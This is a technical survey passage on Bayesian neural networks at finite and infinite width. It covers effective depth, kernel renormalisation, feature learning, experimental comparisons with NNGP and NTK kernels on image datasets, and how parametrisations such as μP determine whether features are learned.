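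### Effective depth

In *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2023) solved the deep linear case exactly for any training set, width and depth, assuming one output, a normal prior on the weights and no noise. Their formulas for the posterior and the marginal likelihood use Meijer G-functions, a broad family of special functions. The posterior mean is again the same at every width and depth: it is the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. Only the variance for inputs outside the span of the training inputs changes.

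The scale-mixture argument carries over to this case. Each hidden layer contributes its own independent factor q with N degrees of freedom, so the kernel is QK with Q = q₁q₂…q_L. In the proportional regime, where n and N grow together at a fixed load, all layers have the same most probable factor:

q = 1 + a(r/Q − 1), with Q = q^L

With one hidden layer, this is the quadratic equation above. At load 1 the solution is Q = r^(L/(L+1)), so for r = 4, Q is 2 with one hidden layer, 2.52 with two and 3.53 with ten.

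Under the prior, the spread of Q depends on L/N, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth of the prior. The output of a deep linear network has kurtosis 3(1 + 2/N)^L, or roughly 3e^(2L/N). For a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/N)^L. Two such ReLU networks with L/N = 0.1 have nearly the same kurtosis, 4.89 with 10 hidden layers of width 100 and 4.94 with 100 layers of width 1,000.

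After conditioning, the relevant quantity is the effective depth of the posterior,

λ = L n / N

The product λ = Ln/N is the ratio of the prior variance of log Q to the variance of its estimate from the data. The prior variance is about 2L/N. The variance of the estimate is about 2/n, the usual value when the logarithm of a variance is estimated from n normal observations. When λ is small the prior determines Q, when it is large the data do, and at λ = 1 they have about equal weight.

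Hanin and Zlokapa prove that λ alone determines Q, for a given r, when depth and dataset are both large but n/N and L/N go to zero. With weight variance 1,

log Q = λ(r/Q − 1)

For r = 4 this gives Q = 1.25 at λ = 0.1, 2.22 at λ = 1 and 3.55 at λ = 10. A linear network with 10 hidden layers of width 10,000 and 1,000 training points has a prior effective depth of 0.001, so its outputs are almost exactly normal before training. Its posterior effective depth is 1, so for r = 4 its predictive variance is about 2.2 times the NNGP value. Good agreement between a network's prior and the Gaussian process is therefore weak evidence that their posteriors agree.

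If the depth grows in proportion to the width and the dataset, Q converges to r, the value a user would get by tuning the weight variance of a shallow network to maximise the marginal likelihood. Hanin and Zlokapa conclude that a very deep linear network with a standard prior predicts as well as a shallow one whose prior was fitted to the data. They also show that the marginal likelihood rises with λ, which they regard as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. However, all linear networks compute linear functions and here they all have the same posterior mean, so the extra depth improves only the scale of the error bars, which a user could also do with a one-parameter fit.

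There is less evidence about nonlinear networks. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024) studies networks whose φ is close to the identity and reports partial confirmation that Ln/N is again the effective depth of the posterior.

### Deep nonlinear networks in the proportional regime

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an approximate theory for networks that are deep, nonlinear and about as wide as the dataset is large. In a linear network, the kernel matrix K̂ of each hidden layer, given the layer below, has a Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of N matrices ggᵀ with independent normal vectors g. For any fixed vector t, the number tᵀK̂t therefore equals its mean multiplied by a chi-squared variable divided by N. This property reduced the random matrix to a random number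 in the linear case.

In a nonlinear network the vectors are not normal, and the kernel matrix is not Wishart. Baglioni and colleagues calculate as if its fluctuations were, and take its mean from the NNGP recursion. They call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz, an ansatz being an assumed form for a solution. The result is the same as for a linear network, except that K is now the NNGP kernel of the nonlinear network. The L factors are the values that minimise

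Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N) log det(I + QK/s²) + (1/N) yᵀ(QK + s²I)⁻¹y

Predictions then follow from the usual regression formulas with QK in place of K, a replacement that physicists call kernel renormalisation. When n/N goes to zero, the last two terms vanish, every factor equals 1 and the posterior reduces to the NNGP posterior. For ReLU, the theory matches one that Li and Sompolinsky proposed in 2021 without a derivation.

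The ansatz cannot hold for every vector t. For one ReLU input with K = 2, the variance of K̂ is 20/N, as calculated earlier, but a Wishart matrix would give 8/N. Baglioni and colleagues need the property only for the combinations of training points that matter most for the marginal likelihood, which typically involve many points. They tested it by estimating how probable extreme values of Q are under the prior of real networks, at load 1 and with up to 500 inputs. Extreme values matter because the posterior can lie many standard deviations from the prior mean, as in the example with Q = 2. For the error function, the estimates were close to the theory, although large values of Q were somewhat rarer than predicted. For ReLU, the deviations were larger, and extreme values in both directions were more common than predicted.

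### How well the theory fits

Baglioni and colleagues ran their main tests on fully connected networks with 200 units per hidden layer, up to about ten hidden layers, and at most 500 training points, so the load (the ratio of training points to width) was at most 2.5. Each network had one output and learned either to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images or to fit a linear function of random normal inputs. The noise variance was 0.1. They sampled the weight posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, using around 10 million steps per setting, and measured the average squared error on the training points and on 1,000 test points.

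The NNGP prediction became worse as the depth or the load increased, and in some cases it gave the wrong trend with depth. To measure the improvement, Baglioni and colleagues computed the share of the gap between the NNGP and the sampled networks that the new theory explains, in terms of squared relative errors. Averaged over the three datasets, the shares were:

| φ | Training error | Test error |
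|---|---|---|
| Error function | 99.0% | 95.3% |
| ReLU | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The worst result on a single dataset was 90.5%. In some ReLU tests on random inputs, the NNGP curve and the theory's curve crossed at about three hidden layers, and the sampled networks followed the theory on both sides of the crossing. A first-order correction proportional to Ln/N has the same sign at every depth, so it could not produce a crossing. This is good evidence that the theory captures more than the leading correction.

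When a network has several outputs, the number Q becomes a matrix with one row and column per output, because the outputs share hidden units. FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, has ten classes, so its matrix has 55 distinct entries. At width 250, with 500 training images and one to five hidden layers, the predicted squared test error was within 5% of the sampled error. For softmax classification, the theory also reproduced a rise in training accuracy and a slight fall in test accuracy as depth increased.

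### Where the theory fails

Baglioni and colleagues found two kinds of failure, both in deep networks at a load of 2.5. In the first, which develops gradually, predictions on random inputs drifted away from the sampled values beyond about three hidden layers. For the error function, the mismatch in test error reached 5–8%. The approximation introduces an error at each layer, so they expect the total error to grow with depth and eventually appear on real images too.

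The second failure occurred in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a noise variance of 0.01. The sampled training and test errors dropped suddenly once the network had six or more hidden layers, whereas both the theory and the NNGP predicted a smooth curve. The drop became sharper as n and N grew at a fixed load, so it isn't an artefact of small networks. Four different sampling algorithms reproduced the drop.

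Part of the discrepancy arises because each chain's error first settled on a plateau that agreed with the theory, then fell and never went back up. The plateau lasted millions of steps with some algorithms and a few hundred with the most efficient one. The theory therefore describes a metastable state, which looks like equilibrium for a long time but is not the true posterior. Baglioni and colleagues do not know what causes the transition. The transition also makes the sampled results harder to trust at high load and depth, since a run that stopped on the plateau would appear to have converged and would agree with the theory. Overall, they judge that the theory works best at loads up to about 1.

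### Feature learning behind a single number

A rescaled NNGP kernel predicts the outputs of these networks well, but the hidden layers do change. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, calculated the changes for one hidden layer in the proportional regime. Without noise and with output weight variance 1, the posterior average of the hidden-layer kernel is

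K + (1/N)(yyᵀ/Q − K)

For targets of +1 and −1, the term yyᵀ/(QN) changes each entry of the kernel matrix by order 1/N, which is negligible in a wide network. But these changes all align with the labels, so together they add a/Q along the unit vector y/√n. At load a = 1 with Q = 2, this is 0.5 at any width.

Corti and colleagues measured this effect by the distance between the average hidden activations of the two classes. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, the squared distance peaked at an intermediate noise variance. The peak nearly disappeared when they randomised the labels, and it faded as the load went to zero. The input weights are independent under the prior, but the calculation gives them posterior correlations that grow almost linearly with the load. A good fit by a rescaled kernel therefore does not show that the hidden layers kept their prior distribution.

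Baglioni and colleagues found the same contrast in a more extreme setting. They divided the network's output by a further √N, a mean-field parametrisation in which the hidden layers must change substantially to fit targets of ordinary size. The networks had four hidden ReLU layers and were trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At width 4,000, the last hidden layer's kernel had a clear block for each class, but the rescaled NNGP kernel did not. The rescaled kernel still predicted the test error well. These networks had lower test error than those with the standard scaling, almost entirely because their predictive variance was smaller. The posterior means were about equally accurate.

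### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, finite width changes the shape of the kernel as well as its scale. For one hidden layer with p positions and a separate output weight for each position, Baglioni and colleagues give the kernel as

K_Q(x, x′) = (1/p) Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ(x, x′)

where kᵢⱼ(x, x′) is the infinite-width covariance between position i of image x and position j of image x′, and Q is now a random p-by-p matrix. With infinitely many channels Q is the identity, so only matching positions count. This is why sharing a filter across positions made no difference in the limit. With finitely many channels, the entries of Q for different positions are not zero, and the data can make some of them larger than others. Sharing filters then matters, because without it the covariances between different positions would be zero.

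In deeper convolutional networks, Q has a row and a column for every path from the output back to a position in the first hidden layer. The derivation requires a further approximation, which replaces the effect of φ on each kernel entry with its infinite-width value.

Because Q no longer multiplies the whole kernel, it does not cancel from the posterior mean even without noise. The experiments used 500 training images from FashionMNIST and a noise variance of 0.1. At 125 channels, a load of 4, finite width appreciably shifted the predicted means for individual test images. For two networks that separated pullovers from coats, the theory reproduced much of this image-to-image variation and the increase in predictive variance. For a network that classified all ten classes, the theory predicted the trends in accuracy as the number of channels changed but overestimated many of the shifts in individual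 class scores.

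## Experiments comparing finite networks with their infinite limits

A finite network that differs from its infinite limit may predict better or worse than the limit. Baglioni and colleagues measured how closely the limit describes sampled networks, and other researchers have measured whether the finite network or the limit makes smaller errors on new data. The large comparisons date from 2017 to 2023. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly smaller and sample the posterior directly.

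### The first tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee and colleagues compared exact NNGP regression with fully connected networks trained by Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Both methods treated classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine. An automatic search tuned the networks' learning rate and initial weight and bias variances on validation images. The same images decided the best depth and width for the networks and the best depth and variances for the NNGP. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

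| Training images | ReLU network | ReLU NNGP | tanh network | tanh NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.52 | 92.79 | 92.54 | 92.66 |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.71 | 97.65 | 97.45 | 97.73 |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.64 | 98.75 | 98.57 | 98.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.25 | 36.08 | 33.78 | 37.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.45 | 47.80 | 44.29 | 47.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.13 | 55.66 | 50.34 | 55.58 |

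The NNGP was more accurate than the finite network in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The MNIST margins are too small to mean much. With 50,000 training images, the ReLU kernel classified 11 more of the 10,000 test images correctly, a difference of about one standard error. On CIFAR-10 the NNGP led by 2 to 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5. None of these models reached 56% accuracy there, because a fully connected architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours.

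Accuracy generally approached that of the NNGP as the networks widened. Among 180 networks with five hidden layers that fitted their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, the widest generalised best. The pattern was less consistent in the main comparison, where only three of the 12 winning networks had 5,000 units per layer, the largest width among them. The best tanh network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images had only 200 units per layer.

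When Lee and colleagues sorted the test images by the NNGP's predicted variance and averaged over groups of 100, the groups with larger predicted variance also had larger squared errors. The kernel's accuracy was highest near the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. Far from that boundary, the accuracy of deep kernels fell towards chance, because the differences between kernel entries became too small for the computer to represent.

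These networks were trained by gradient descent, so the test does not isolate the effect of width on a Bayesian posterior. Matthews and colleagues compared sampled Bayesian networks with their limits and concluded that some published experiments in Bayesian deep learning would have given very similar results with a Gaussian process.

### Three architectures on CIFAR-10

The most thorough comparison is *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* from 2020. Lee and colleagues trained three kinds of ReLU network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images: a fully connected network with three layers of width 2,048, and two convolutional networks, each with eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional network flattened its last layer before the output, and the other used global average pooling. The base networks trained with a small constant learning rate and no weight decay until they fitted the data. The table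 gives test accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, for networks in the NTK parametrisation.

| Architecture | Base network | Tuned network | 64 base networks averaged | NNGP | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46 | 55 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 61 | 77 | 71 | 67 | 67 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81 | 82 | 85 | 78 | 77 |

Both kernels outperformed the base network for the first two architectures and underperformed it for the third. The tuned networks used weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping. Even after this tuning, a single fully connected network performed worse than its kernels.

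Averaging 64 networks with different starting weights closed that gap. As the solution for gradient descent showed, a trained network keeps part of its random starting function. If its prediction at a test input has mean m and variance V over starting weights, its expected squared error against the target y is

(m − y)² + V

and averaging 64 networks reduces the second term to V/64. Kernel regression predicts with the mean, so it has no such term. For fully connected networks, the kernel's advantage was therefore mostly the advantage of averaging. Averaging helped the convolutional networks too, and there the ensembles passed the kernels.

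Comparing one posterior sample with the posterior mean has the same problem. If the data come from the model, the posterior mean's expected squared error against the true function at a test input equals the posterior variance. The expected squared error of a single posterior draw is twice that. A network drawn from the exact NNGP posterior would therefore look worse than the NNGP posterior mean, even though the network's distribution matches the NNGP's.

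Subtracting the network's initial function removes some of the variance with less computation. In the standard parametrisation, it raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 47.8% to 53.2%, but the pooled network's by only about one point. Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the pooled kernel's posterior variance, which is already small relative to its prior variance.

The two kernels differ much less from each other than from the networks. With randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images, the NNGP reached 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8% on the three architectures, and the NTK reached 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7%. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared Bayesian inference with gradient descent at infinite width on MNIST. Its measure of the uncertainty in the test loss agreed between the two methods when the training set was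 large.

### Weight decay, learning rates and early stopping

The base networks were also at a disadvantage because they had no early stopping, whereas the kernels had an equivalent form of regularisation. Lee and colleagues chose each kernel's diagonal term, which acts as noise variance, from 15 values using 5,000 validation images. In their tests with the NTK, this term worked much like stopping gradient descent early, with a smaller term corresponding to longer training.

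Weight decay alone raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 47.8% to 49.8% in the standard parametrisation and from 46.2% to 54.3% in the NTK parametrisation. The two parametrisations can represent the same functions, but the standard one does so with weights smaller by a factor of √N, where N is the layer width, so the same coefficient gives a penalty N times smaller. Lee and colleagues improved the standard networks by multiplying each layer's penalty by its width. The penalty must also grow with width in this way for noisy gradient descent to sample from the NNGP posterior.

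Even in a wide network, weight decay and the diagonal term of the NTK lead to different solutions. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while the diagonal term in effect pulls them towards their starting values.

Learning rates above the critical value, where a wide network stops following its linear approximation, raised accuracy by about one or two points for the fully connected and pooled networks. For the flattened convolutional network, they raised it by five points in the standard parametrisation but barely at all in the NTK parametrisation. Early stopping mattered far more for this network. Combined with weight decay, it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.9% in the NTK parametrisation, nine points above either kernel. Weight decay without early stopping left the network below both kernels. Lee and colleagues could not explain why these settings interact so strongly.

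### An intermediate best width

In most of these experiments, accuracy rose steadily with width. The exception was the flattened convolutional network in the NTK parametrisation, whose accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of channels. Double descent, the drop in accuracy that occurs when a model has only just enough parameters to fit the data, does not explain this peak, because every width tested had more than enough.

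In the infinite limit, filter sharing has no effect unless the network pools. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a convolutional network uses filter sharing only when it is far from this limit. They tested this by shifting the test images. A wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and weight decay lost it much more slowly. This supports the conjecture, but the narrow network also differed from the wide one in weight decay, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of width and weight decay.

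### Bayesian networks that get worse as they widen

In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2020) argued that infinite networks underperform because data cannot change their kernel. The supporting experiment used a linear network with one hidden layer to map 20 four-dimensional inputs to ten outputs, a problem small enough to compute almost exactly. Given the first-layer weights, the targets are jointly normal, so Aitchison estimated the marginal likelihood at each width by averaging the targets' likelihood over 64,000 draws of those weights from the prior.

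When a network with one, two or four hidden units generated the targets, the marginal likelihood was highest at the matching width, as Bayesian theory predicts. Aitchison then introduced a mismatch by multiplying the generating network's inputs by 100, or by setting all but the first input entry to zero, while giving the fitted networks the original inputs. In both cases, predictions improved up to some width and then got worse. The targets can change a narrow network's random kernel far more than a wide one's.

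Some of this benefit is available without a narrow network. Multiplying the inputs by 100 multiplies the covariance of the targets by 10,000, and tuning σ_w² by maximising the marginal likelihood would correct for that. The second mismatch changes the shape of the kernel, so correcting it would take a kernel with a separate scale for each input entry, a common choice in Gaussian process regression.

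Widening a network also increases the range of functions it can represent, which can hide any harm. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, removed this complication by studying deep Gaussian processes. Each hidden unit of such a model is itself a random function from a Gaussian process, so with suitable kernels even a model of width 1 can approximate any continuous function. They proved that these models also converge to an ordinary Gaussian process as they widen. With two squared exponential layers and one-dimensional inputs, the limiting kernel is

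exp( exp(−|x − x′|²/2) − 1 )

The kernel of the infinite-width limit depends only on the distance between inputs, so it suits functions that vary equally fast everywhere. On a noisy step function, a deep Gaussian process of width 1 fitted the jump, but the fit got worse as the width increased.

Pleiss and Cunningham then tested the models on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training points each. They sampled the posteriors with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and kept the prior mean and covariance the same at all widths. The deep Gaussian processes predicted best at width 1 or 2 and got worse almost steadily as they widened. Bayesian ReLU networks with one hidden layer usually did best with 8 to 16 units. Pleiss and Cunningham chose the hyperparameters that maximised the marginal likelihood of the limiting process, which should favour the limit,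 so the better results at small widths are stronger evidence than a comparison with an untuned kernel would give.

In the same setting, with the prior mean and covariance held fixed, a deep Gaussian process with two or three layers had a higher test log-likelihood than the single-layer process on five of the six datasets. On the Boston housing data, the log-likelihood rose from −0.89 with one layer to −0.68 with two and −0.61 with three.

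Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width…*, controlled the mismatch directly. They drew 200 one-dimensional functions for each setting from Gaussian processes with squared exponential, arcsine or arc-cosine kernels. They fitted networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units to each function, again with NUTS, and compared the errors with those of the corresponding NNGP.

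If the target functions are drawn from a Gaussian process with the network's own limiting kernel, no method can have a lower expected squared error than the NNGP mean. When the kernels differed, finite networks could do better, and their advantage grew with the mismatch. The advantage shrank as the width increased and the networks approached the NNGP. For example, on functions drawn using a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, networks with error function or ReLU activations mostly outperformed their infinite limits.

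Yao and colleagues looked for the reason by writing each function as a sum of cosines of different frequencies. Narrow networks gave large coefficients more prior probability than the NNGP did. When they removed the highest frequencies from the network's prior, its predictions got worse. When they instead removed high frequencies from the data, the finite networks' posteriors concentrated those coefficients around zero, as in the true process. This suggests that these heavy tails let a narrow network use whichever frequencies the data require. But each comparison used an NNGP with the same weight and bias variances as the network, so tuning the kernel could have removed some of the mismatch.

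### Inexact sampling and small datasets

The results of Pleiss and Cunningham and of Yao and colleagues depend on sampling posteriors with many separated peaks. Pleiss and Cunningham suspect that width 2 beat width 1 for some deep Gaussian processes only because the narrowest model was hard to sample. Narrow networks are generally harder to sample, since sampling gets easier as width grows and a suitably transformed posterior approaches a normal distribution. Incomplete sampling could therefore distort the results for narrow networks more than those for wide ones.

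*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on noisy observations of sin(10x)x². The sampler predicted more accurately than the mean-field approximation at every width and for every activation function, but its credible intervals were too narrow to cover the true function. Either a chain that visits only part of the posterior or a poor prior would produce such intervals. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) sampled a ReLU network of width 128 trained on a step function. Even in this small problem, Langevin sampling with an accept-or-reject correction converged more reliably than Langevin sampling with stochastic gradients. The experiment recorded the output at a test input chosen because two theories disagree strongly there, so it does not measure the typical gap between the network and the NNGP.

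Baglioni and colleagues sampled their deep ReLU networks past a metastable plateau, because stopping there would have overstated the finite networks' error. They averaged the error over individual posterior draws, so it includes the predictive variance for both the network and the NNGP. This avoids the bias against single draws, but the errors are not comparable with those of a posterior mean.

The datasets are small because this kind of sampling is slow. Pleiss and Cunningham's best networks had at most 16 units for up to 1,000 training points. On the largest datasets, that is a load of more than 60, far above the loads at which Baglioni and colleagues tested their theory. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used Langevin dynamics to train networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a finite-width theory predicted their test error better than the infinite limit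 did. Together with Baglioni and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that finite posteriors differ from the NNGP at moderate loads. Neither experiment shows that a narrower network would be more accurate on a full-sized image dataset.

### Regularised networks trained by gradient descent

Training with weight decay finds the most probable weights under a normal prior, so Pleiss and Cunningham asked whether width also harms ordinary networks. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 MNIST images, using the same weight decay at every width. Accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000 with stronger weight decay, but wider networks tended to do better when it was very weak. Weaker weight decay also seemed to give better accuracy overall. On CIFAR-10, residual networks (convolutional networks whose layers add to their input) with 8 and 14 layers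 did best at widths between 500 and 1,000.

The MNIST results suggest that tuning the weight decay separately at each width, as a practitioner would, could remove the peak. Pleiss and Cunningham kept the weight decay fixed across widths because this corresponds to a fixed prior. They note that other hyperparameters might change the result for residual networks.

It is also unclear whether lost kernel flexibility caused these peaks. Aitchison showed that in deep linear networks, the most probable weights move the hidden-layer kernels from input similarities towards label similarities by the same proportions at every width. Only the full posterior becomes less flexible as the network widens. A regularised network trained by gradient descent is therefore a poor substitute for a Bayesian posterior when studying how width affects kernel flexibility, even though the two share a prior.

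### How accuracy grows with data

The kernel experiments above used at most 50,000 training images. Adlam and colleagues used up to five million from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They tested the kernels of a three-layer fully connected network, an eight-layer convolutional network without pooling, and the Myrtle network. Beyond the first hundred or so examples, the squared test error fell as a power of the number of training images, over four to five orders of magnitude in that number. The exponent was larger for the more complex kernels, so their advantage grew with the amount of data. The exponent was also larger for test images that resembled the training images more closely.

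The fully connected kernel classified 78.6% of held-out synthetic images correctly with two million training images. The convolutional kernel reached 86.5% with five million, and the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% with only 1.6 million. A finite residual network trained on CIFAR-5m reached 89.4%, so the best kernel matched a standard network when data was plentiful. Because the two have different architectures, this comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

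The result was different with data augmentation. Adlam and colleagues expanded the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images to a million by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them, then solved the regression on the full set. The table compares these kernels with the best results they cite for finite networks of the same type trained with augmentation.

| Architecture | Kernel, 20 times augmented | Finite network, augmented |
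|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Myrtle | 91.2% | 96.0% |

Finite networks led by four to five points in every row, including the fully connected one, where the kernel had been more accurate without augmentation. The Myrtle kernel's 91.2% was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method in 2023, but its error rate of 8.8% was more than twice the network's 4.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10, the gap widened to 10.4 points, with the kernel at 79.4% and the network at 89.8%.

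Kernels did better with less data or less familiar kinds of input. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without augmentation, compared with 43.1% and 45.4% for two modern finite networks. Kernel regression beat the best reported method on three of six tests in a benchmark for predicting the effects of protein mutations. Trained on about 350,000 molecules, a kernel for graph networks had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for plain finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best method at the time.

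### Kernels before and after training

A finite network can change its kernel during training, which may explain why it still outperforms the infinite network on images. Aitchison trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared its hidden-layer kernels on test images with those of the infinite network. The kernels were highly correlated before training, but afterward the correlation was about 0.5 in the first block of layers and almost zero in the last. The trained network's kernels were also more correlated with the similarities between labels in later layers. The marginal likelihood of the labels under a Gaussian process with these kernels grew much faster from layer to layer in the trained network than in the infinite one.

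*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026) tested how much such a change improves predictions. The network predicted T_c, a critical temperature, for different materials. On the study's first error measure, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's tangent kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the kernel at random initialisation. The trained kernel therefore accounted for almost all of the network's advantage over its initial kernel. The untrained kernel came from a finite network, so its error includes some random variation that an infinite-width kernel would not have, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to that alone.

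## Choosing a width

The right width depends on what the network is for. The closed-form posterior describes a network accurately only if the network is very wide. Learning features requires avoiding the standard limit, either by keeping the network narrow or by changing how its weights and learning rates scale with width. For other decisions, such as comparing depths or architectures, the kernel alone may be enough.

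### Matching the Gaussian process

A network's prior is close to its Gaussian process when L/N is small, and its posterior is close when Ln/N is small. The table gives both ratios for L = 3 hidden layers and n = 1,000 training points. The last two columns apply the proportional-regime formula for linear networks without noise, for targets about twice as large as is typical under the prior (r = 4). Q is the factor by which finite width multiplies the predictive variance.

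| Width N | L/N | Ln/N | Q | Error bars relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | 15 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 1.5 | 2.39 | 1.55 |
| 20,000 | 0.00015 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

L/N is small for all three networks. Even at width 200, the output of a linear network has kurtosis 3.09, close to the 3 of a normal distribution. Only the widest network has Ln/N well below 1, and its error bars are still 15% wider than those of the infinite-width limit. Bringing the variance within 5% of the limit's would take a width of about 170,000.

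Correcting the scale of the prior takes much less computation than widening the network. Multiplying the output weight variance by r makes the most probable Q equal to 1 at every width. For a linear network without noise, this removes the main difference from the limit. A single factor cannot correct changes in the shape of a nonlinear network's kernel.

The Ln/N rule has been proved only for deep linear networks. For nonlinear networks it rests on experiments such as those of Baglioni and colleagues, who note that theorists understand networks well only when at least one of depth, nonlinearity and finite width is missing. A cut-off such as Ln/N < 0.1 for a ReLU network is therefore a guess.

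Approximating a Gaussian process with a network of width 20,000 also takes a lot of computation here. Passing a single input through the two weight matrices between its hidden layers takes about 1.6 × 10⁹ operations, while factorising the kernel matrix for all 1,000 points takes 3.3 × 10⁸. With this little data, it is better to use the limit itself unless the architecture's kernel is hard to compute. With a lot of data, last-layer inference in a network with three hidden layers is faster than exact NNGP inference only if the network is so narrow that Ln/N is above about 5.6, which is far from the infinite-width limit.

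### A Bayesian limit that learns features

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, explain the loss of feature learning by writing the posterior in terms of the hidden layers' kernel matrices. The log prior density of these matrices grows in proportion to the width N, while the log-likelihood of the targets stays the same size. The prior therefore comes to dominate the likelihood, and every kernel matrix converges to its NNGP value.

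Their remedy is to let the number of outputs grow with N too, which for real data means copying the targets N times. The log-likelihood then grows as fast as the log prior. For deep Gaussian processes, the kernel matrices G₁, …, G_L settle at the values that maximise

log p(y | G_L) − Σ_ℓ KL( N(0, G_ℓ) ‖ N(0, K(G_ℓ₋₁)) )

when all layers have the same width. Here N(0, G) is a normal distribution with covariance G, and K(·) is one step of the kernel recursion. The likelihood favours kernels that suit the targets, and the KL terms keep each layer close to what the layer below implies. With 50 data points and two hidden layers of 1,024 units, the kernels of a trained deep Gaussian process closely matched this solution.

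Copying the targets N times is the same as raising the likelihood to the power N, or tempering it with T = 1/N. The result is not the posterior for the original data, so the model can learn features but its error bars lose their usual meaning. Exact optimisation takes cubic time in n, although Yang and colleagues give an inducing-point version that takes linear time.

### How the parametrisation decides

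Whether a network trained by gradient descent learns features in the infinite-width limit depends on its parametrisation, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates change with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) classified these rules and introduced the maximal update parametrisation (μP). The table gives each rule in terms of the weights the network actually applies and the learning rates for plain stochastic gradient descent, where η is a constant. Under every rule, the hidden weights start with variance of order 1/N.

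| Parametrisation | Variance of output weights | Initial output | Rate, input weights | Rate, hidden weights | Rate, output weights | Features change at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a stable rate | 1/N | Order 1 | η/N | η/N | η/N | No |
| NTK | 1/N | Order 1 | η | η/N | η/N | No |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1/N² | Order 1/√N | ηN | None | η/N | Yes |
| μP | 1/N² | Order 1/√N | ηN | η | η/N | Yes |

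With one hidden layer, μP and the mean-field parametrisation are the same. μP extends the idea to deeper networks with ordinary random initialisation.

One gradient step shows why the rules differ. Take one hidden layer without biases and a training example x₁ with target y₁. If the input weights have learning rate η_in, the pre-activation of unit j at another input x changes by

−η_in (f(x₁) − y₁) vⱼ φ′(zⱼ(x₁)) (x₁·x)

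In the NTK parametrisation, η_in is constant and vⱼ is of order 1/√N, so at width 10,000 each unit changes by about 1%. In μP, vⱼ is of order 1/N but η_in grows as N, so the change is of order 1 at every width. The output changes by a similar amount in both cases, because the N small changes in the NTK parametrisation add up. The standard parametrisation with a constant learning rate is unstable because one step on the output weights changes f by η times a sum of N squared activations, which grows with N. Dividing every learning rate by N prevents this but leaves the input weights almost fixed.

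Yang and Hu proved that if a rule of this kind keeps training stable and lets it change the function, then in the limit either the features change or training reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes that φ is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU and that the number of training steps stays fixed as N grows.

Feature learning in this limit rules out a Bayesian interpretation. The network's output starts at exactly zero, and training leads to the same function whatever the random starting weights, so an ensemble of these networks has no spread to calculate error bars from.

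Under μP, the evidence favours making the network as wide as the budget allows. Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width limit for word embeddings and few-shot image classification. This limit outperformed fixed-kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that, among four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 and the same hyperparameters, wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training, though with a single run per width. Most of the experiments in which narrow networks won used the standard scaling with a fixed prior or fixed weight decay, so they do not contradict these results.

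### Copying a learning rate from a narrow network

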